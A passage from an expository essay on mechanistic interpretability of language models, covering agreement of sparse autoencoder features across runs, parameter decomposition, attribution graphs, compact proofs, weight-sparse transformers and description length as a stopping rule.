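The four predictions are based on this idea. The tests used two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which turn a text into a single vector for uses such as search.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Many features in a small dictionary appear in every larger one | About 70% of 4,096 latents matched in all five larger dictionaries |
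| Dictionaries trained on different texts share features | 26–59% matched |
| A large enough dictionary has both general and specific features | Scores were best at every level with 65,536 or 131,072 latents |
| Dictionaries for different models share features | About 11,000 of 131,072 latents in each were active on similar texts |

As a comparison for the second test, Peng and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. Usually about 1 per cent of its directions matched across the different sets of texts, and never more than 15 per cent. So the similarity of the texts does not by itself explain why the autoencoders agreed.

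The third test is relevant to feature absorption. In one model, the latent for inputs beginning with "a" got worse as the dictionary grew, then recovered at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries have as many active latents as the largest ones. The general feature may therefore be missing because the autoencoder can use too few latents at once, not because the model lacks it.

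These results are stronger evidence for a common core of features than for a complete list. In the first test, 70 per cent of 4,096 latents is about 2,900, only 2 per cent of the largest dictionary. About 8 per cent of latents matched between the two models. The theory allows for this because it guarantees recovery only of common features. It can also fit Paulo and Belrose's finding that the shared fraction falls as dictionaries grow, because the number of shared features may still rise.

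### What would settle the matter

Peng and colleagues varied the size of the dictionary and the texts, but their main tests did not isolate the effect of the seed. They also studied finished embeddings, not the layers of a text-generating model. A stronger test would train many dictionaries on such layers and vary the seed, texts and size together. If there is a fixed list, the shared core should grow with size and training, and the remaining differences should involve increasingly rare features. It would be evidence against a fixed list if dictionaries with equal error and sparsity kept differing in common features that affect the model's output. The 8 per cent plateau on GPT-2 is a mild version of this result, since those latents were rarely active and had little effect.

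Nelson and colleagues call agreement between runs a prerequisite for finding a model's true features. Agreement is not sufficient, because every run may make the same mistake. The sparsity penalty, for example, favours a latent for "short" that has absorbed "starts with S", so that latent could recur across runs. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues also trained each autoencoder on the data in the same order, which probably made their runs easier to match. To test whether the shared units are the true features, researchers would also need to intervene on them in cases where rival lists predict different outputs.

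Agreement would be most convincing between methods with different assumptions. If a method that did not look for sparse directions found the same units as sparse autoencoders, that would be stronger evidence than agreement among sparse autoencoders trained with another hundred random seeds.

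## Whether a list can be both complete and short

One list of a language model's operations is the same whoever writes it down, because it is simply the arithmetic that the computer performs. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, study a model small enough to make the count easy. It has four layers and about 67 million parameters, and it represents each position in a text by 768 numbers, which every layer updates. Processing one token takes roughly these multiplications, nearly all of them followed by an addition:

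| Step | Multiplications |
|---|---|
| Attention: four matrices in each layer | 4 × 4 × 768 × 768 = 9.4 million |
| Neurons: two matrices in each layer | 4 × 2 × 768 × 3,072 = 18.9 million |
| Scoring 50,277 possible next tokens | 50,277 × 768 = 38.6 million |
| Total | 66.9 million |

Comparing the token with earlier ones adds at most about 3 million multiply-and-add steps. A person who did one step per second without a break would need just over two years to process a single token.

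The list leaves almost nothing out, but it is the same for every text. The model performs the same multiplications in the same order whether it predicts "her" or a closing bracket, and only the numbers differ. Someone who asks why it predicted "her" wants a shorter list specific to that prediction, and needs to know what was lost by shortening it.

### Splitting the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues split the model's weights instead of its activations. A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another, and the simplest kind does so through a single number. It measures how strongly the input points in one direction, V, and writes that amount of another direction, U, to the output. Mathematicians call such a matrix rank-one. The method rewrites each matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents plus a small remainder:

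W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

In the exclusive-or network, for example, the four weights into the middle layer are all 1. They form a single subcomponent, which reads x₁ + x₂ and writes it to both neurons. This decomposition contains neither the carry nor AND, because both arise only when ReLU acts on the sum.

There are endlessly many ways to write a matrix as such a sum. Bushnaq and colleagues train the subcomponents to meet four requirements:

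- They add up to the model's original weights.
- As few of them as possible matter on any one input.
- The output stays the same whichever of the others someone removes, in any combination.
- Each one is as simple as possible.

A rank-one subcomponent can still be too complex. In one known construction, eight separate circuits, only one of which is in use at a time, add up to a single rank-one matrix. Training therefore also penalises subcomponents that matter often. A subcomponent that matters at n positions adds about n log₂(1 + n) to the penalty, so one that matters at 500 positions adds 4,484, while two that matter at 250 each add 3,986 in total. The penalty therefore favours separating two jobs that fit into one matrix.

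To decide what matters, a second network gives each subcomponent a causal importance g, from 0 to 1, at every position in the text. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 has to stay at full strength. One with an importance of 0 may have any strength from 0 to 1. In general, its strength is

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. Random ablation picks each r by chance. Adversarial ablation uses a search procedure to find the values of r that change the model's predictions most. Training then adjusts the subcomponents and their importances to keep the predictions close to the original ones under both kinds of ablation.

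Switching off all the unimportant subcomponents at once and checking the output would be easier, but that test is too weak because effects can cancel out. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a word's score and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone would change the score, so both belong in the explanation.

A more serious problem is that a list could pass this easier test without describing the model at all. For each training text, someone could invent a component, with any weights that work, that reproduces the model's output on that text. They could mark each component as important only for its own text, then add one last component that makes them all sum to the model's actual weights. With the unimportant components all switched off, the output would match the model's on every training text, but the list would be a lookup table, made without looking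 inside the model. The table fails once some of the unimportant components are allowed to stay on, because components made for other texts then interfere.

The stricter requirement also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of subcomponents accounts for the output on one text and another set accounts for the output on a different text, the two sets together should still give the right output on both.

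### What the shorter list loses

The decomposition started with 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were in use at the end of training. On average, about 205 mattered at each position. Applying a subcomponent takes one multiplication for each number in its two directions, so applying 205 takes between 0.3 and 0.8 million multiplications. Applying the full matrices takes 28 million, not counting the step that scores possible next tokens, which Bushnaq and colleagues left unchanged.

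To see how much this saving worsens the model's predictions, they measured the loss, which is lower when a model gives the correct next token a higher probability. Loss falls more and more slowly during training, so they also report how much of its training the original model needed to reach the same loss.

| What is switched on | Loss | Share of the original training |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
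| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones fully, others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The full set of subcomponents almost matches the model, but the short list predicts only about as well as the model did a tenth of the way through its training. This is a good result by the standards of the field. An earlier study replaced one layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million latents, and the result performed as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute, although comparisons between such different models are rough. But the short list is still incomplete, because it loses most of what the model learned in the last nine tenths of its training.

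The gap is larger under adversarial ablation. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the divergence between the original predictions and those of the ablated model, which is zero when the two are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the worst ablation and 25 after 160 steps. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so the ablated model did far worse than guessing. Removing the wrong combination of supposedly unimportant subcomponents can therefore ruin the predictions.

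Some failures of this kind may not matter. A model might have 1,000 circuits that it isn't using on some input, half of which add 0.01 to a word's score and half of which subtract 0.01. Together they have no effect, but a search that removed all the negative ones would raise the score by 5. Including all 1,000 in the explanation would make it much longer, only to cover an ablation nobody would otherwise perform. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness to require, and suggest basing the answer on the ablations people are likely to want. They also think their own decomposition should be more robust than it is.

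The figure of 205 does not include the information needed to determine which 205 to list. Judging by its published dimensions, the network that predicts the importances has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. A person can read the finished list for one position without this network, but would need it or a substitute to find the list for a new text.

### A stable number of units

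Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition, allowing half, twice and four times as many subcomponents. Each run used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them, under a somewhat different definition of use from the one that gives 9,972. Sparsity and accuracy stayed about the same. For comparison, they trained transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate what a layer computes instead of rewriting its activations. Transcoders with 4,000 entries and with 32,000 entries both used nearly all of them, a sign of feature splitting.

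This is good evidence that the length of the list depends on the model and the training objective, not on how long a list the researchers allow. It does not show that the list always contains the same items. When Bushnaq and colleagues changed only the random seed, the average cosine similarity between a subcomponent and its closest match in another run was 0.28, compared with 0.01 for subcomponents with random starting values. For output directions, the subcomponents scored 0.48 and transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that there may be a range of equally faithful decompositions instead of one correct set.

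### One bracket, two lists

After the text "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that would preserve this prediction. They needed 158 subcomponents when they tested candidate sets with random and adversarial ablation, but 14 when they switched everything else off.

Both lists include two subcomponents that strongly promote ">". Removing just these two from the model lowers the probability of ">" to 0.046, and the model predicts other closing marks instead, such as ")". It apparently still represents that something is open, but not what kind of bracket would close it.

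The two kinds of test give different results for other parts. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the second layer's attention outputs at the position of "v" from the full model, the probability of ">" fell to 0.015. When they removed the same outputs with everything outside the list of 158 switched off, the probability stayed close to 1. Someone who used only the second, easier test would wrongly conclude that the model does not need these outputs.

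They found the same pattern for "The princess lost", after which the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586.

| Subcomponents on the list | Probability of "her" with the rest off | Under adversarial ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | less than 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The list of six is easy to follow. Four subcomponents carry information about being female from "princess" to the next position, and two respond to the verb "lost" by making a pronoun more likely. But these six predict "her" much more confidently than the model does, because the list omits the subcomponents that favour other words. The longer list also predicts "her" too confidently when all other subcomponents are turned off, and its lower score under adversarial ablation shows that it is still incomplete.

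Six subcomponents are enough to produce "her", but an explanation of what the model did has to list at least 150. The stopping rule therefore changes the length of the explanation by a factor of 25 here, and by a factor of 11 for the bracket, even though the model and its subcomponents are the same.

### Attribution graphs and error terms

Bushnaq and colleagues display both lists as attribution graphs, in which arrows show how strongly one subcomponent influenced another on a particular text. Each arrow's strength is the product of three numbers:

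sensitivity of the target to the source × activation of the source × causal importance of the source.

They concede that nobody can calculate the model's output from such a graph alone. The sensitivity is the effect of a very small change, and larger changes may have different effects. For example, an attention head that already gives nearly all its attention to one token barely reacts to a small change in its input, but it might attend to other tokens if a researcher removed that input. The graph lists the parts and estimates their influence, but a complete decomposition would also give the rule for combining them.

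Anthropic's attribution graphs have a further gap. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trace the steps of a "replacement model", in which transcoders stand in for the layers of neurons. The transcoders only approximate those layers. As the documentation of *circuit-tracer*, a software package for making such graphs, explains, the graphs therefore contain error nodes as well as features and input tokens. An error node represents whatever the transcoder got wrong at that point:

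output of the real layer = sum of the active features + error.

This equation holds for any dictionary, even an empty one, where the error is the layer's whole output. Error nodes make the sum exact but leave their contents unexplained, so a graph is only as good as the share of the computation that does not pass through them. The remainder Δ in a parameter decomposition has a similar place in the sum, but Bushnaq and colleagues train the model to work without it, and omitting it raises the loss only from 2.71 to 2.72.

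The replacement model also keeps attention patterns frozen, as the LessWrong post *What is the functional role of SAE errors* mentions. It copies from the original model how much each position attends to each other position, so the graph does not explain why the model attended where it did. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) adds that the connections between features are noisy when viewed across all texts, so researchers have to draw a new graph for each text.

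Bushnaq and colleagues tested how well transcoders can replace the neurons of their own small model. They trained some transcoders to match the model's predictions while each received the original model's activations. The best of these raised the loss by only 0.18 when tested the same way, but the loss rose by about 2.9 to 3.5 when each transcoder received activations altered by the earlier ones. The subcomponents raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 under either condition. A low error in one test can therefore result from how the replacement was trained, even if it does not compute what the original computes.

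### Shorter proofs and what they leave out

Addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2, is a standard test case for explaining networks. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found a human-readable algorithm in a small transformer trained on such sums. But according to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), they did not explain how the layer of neurons carried out its part of the algorithm. Another team ran every possible input through a similar network and recorded what the neurons produced. This record describes the layer completely but does not compress it, because it is the same table of inputs and outputs that needed explaining. The table has 10,000 entries for two numbers below 100 and would have a million for three. The 2024 paper instead explains the neurons as performing numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up narrow strips.

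Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured what understanding adds to a table of this kind. They trained 151 transformers, each with a single attention head and no neurons, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers' average accuracy was 99.92 per cent. The head copies what it attends to, and it gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. A number therefore gets more than 200,000 times as much attention as a number ten below it.

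They then used this explanation to prove that a network's accuracy could not be below a certain level. For anything the explanation left out, the proof had to assume the worst possible values, much as in adversarial ablation. They compared several kinds of proof:

- The longest runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs and uses no explanation.
- A shorter proof relies on the head's output being a weighted average. If the network is right on certain simpler inputs, each with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on inputs that mix them. The proof needs to check only the simpler ones.
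- The shortest proofs also use the attention pattern. They treat numbers well below the largest as a group and assume the worst about which of them are present.

| What the proof uses | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| The attention pattern as well | about 2 million | 70.2% |

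The shorter proofs needed more understanding but guaranteed less. Among proofs of similar length, guarantees tended to be stronger for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. Gross and colleagues could not shorten the part about copying, apparently because they did not understand how the weights implement it.

Much of the difficulty came from small errors that build up. The head's attention pattern depends on a product of four matrices, which a rank-one matrix approximates well. Approximating each of the four separately takes less computation, and each error is still small. But the proof then has to assume that the errors combine in the worst way, so it overestimates the total error by orders of magnitude and its guarantee is worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors don't build up in practice. If they are right, some networks have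 a short, nearly accurate explanation whose accuracy has no short proof.

### Networks trained to have short explanations

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI changed the network instead of the method of explanation. They trained transformers on Python code with most weights forced to be zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections to trace.

For each of 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit in the network that could still choose well between two possible next tokens when everything outside it was fixed at its average activation. These circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

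One circuit determines whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to both kinds of opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It responds to opening brackets and averages that response over the whole text to estimate how deeply the list is nested. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average, causing the model to close a nested list with one bracket too few. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting a new error in this way is better evidence for the explanation than reproducing answers the researchers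 already had.

The circuits are short partly because of the test, which fixes everything outside the circuit at its average. This resembles the test that produced the list of 14 subcomponents, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their test is an imperfect measure of faithfulness. But they also ran the reverse test, removing only the circuit, and this severely damaged performance. The circuits are also short because each covers only one task. The six main channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, most of which play no part in closing lists.

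*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be interpreted one at a time, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models. A single weight can still contribute to several circuits in different ways.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, so anyone building a leading model is unlikely to use them. Gao and colleagues therefore trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with maps that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened and translated that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close with the other mark. This suggests that a sparse model can help explain an ordinary one, though Gao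 and colleagues call the results preliminary. They add that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

### Description length as a stopping rule

Researchers can use description length to choose between a longer list and a less accurate one. They add the length of the explanation to the number of bits needed to correct its remaining errors, and keep splitting or merging units until no change would reduce the total.

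For example, suppose the coloured shapes from the discussion of larger dictionaries come in three colours and three shapes, each definition takes D bits, and someone wants to describe N objects. Choosing one colour out of three takes log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.58, and choosing one combination out of nine takes about 3.17.

| Dictionary | All nine combinations occur | Only three occur, with no colour or shape repeated |
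|---|---|---|
| Three colours and three shapes | 6D + 3.17N | 6D + 3.17N |
| One entry for each combination that occurs | 9D + 3.17N | 3D + 1.58N |

If all nine combinations of three colours and three shapes are equally common, listing colours and shapes separately gives the shorter description, whereas a sparsity penalty would favour the combinations. If every red object is a circle, every blue one a square and every green one a triangle, the combinations are the better units. Choosing the shortest description can therefore separate useful compounds from redundant ones, but the result depends on the data as well as on the network.

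Bushnaq and colleagues use description length to decide which subcomponents belong together in a larger component. They minimise

s₁(log₂ k + αr₁) + s₂(log₂ k + αr₂) + … + sₖ(log₂ k + αrₖ),

where k is the number of components, sᵢ is how often component i matters, and rᵢ is the number of subcomponents in it. The term log₂ k is the cost of naming a component to someone who already has the dictionary. The term αrᵢ is the cost of describing it to someone who doesn't. The weight α sets how much the needs of that second person count.

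Take two subcomponents that matter equally often, and let q be the proportion of those occasions on which they matter together. Merging them shortens the description if

α < q log₂ k / (2(1 − q)).

With 10,000 components, log₂ k is about 13.3. If α is 1, the two merge when they matter together more than 13 per cent of the time. This threshold rises to 60 per cent if α is 10 and 94 per cent if α is 100. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully, because they found single subcomponents clear enough to work with. Description length gives a definite stopping point here only after someone has decided who the explanation is for.

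Bushnaq and colleagues want a short description of the computation, including what happens at each neuron, but their method shortens only the description of the weights in use. They say they still have no general way to measure how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

Finally, the number of bits depends on the language of the description. The nouns and roles that McCoy and colleagues studied need 160 units in a language that can only add directions together, but 82 in one that can also multiply them. The first language needs a separate unit for each combination, such as "cats as subject", which the second can build by multiplying a noun by a role.

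A standard theorem limits this dependence for languages in which someone can write any program. If K_A(x) and K_B(x) are the lengths of the shortest descriptions of x in languages A and B, then

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c,

where c is the length of a program in A that translates from B, and is the same for every x. The theorem does not apply to a language that can express only sums of rank-one matrices.

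For a single prediction, c can be larger than the explanation. Naming 14 of the 9,972 subcomponents takes about 190 bits and naming 158 takes about 2,100, while a translation program could easily take thousands of bits. Changing the language could therefore change which of two short explanations is shorter. Naming 205 subcomponents at each of a million positions takes about 2,700 bits per position, or 2.7 billion bits in total, so a few thousand more or less would hardly matter. This makes description length more useful for choosing a dictionary for the whole model than for choosing the parts of one state. It doesn't help choose between the two lists for the exclusive-or network, because their lengths differ by only a few bits and which is shorter depends on the operations the language already has.
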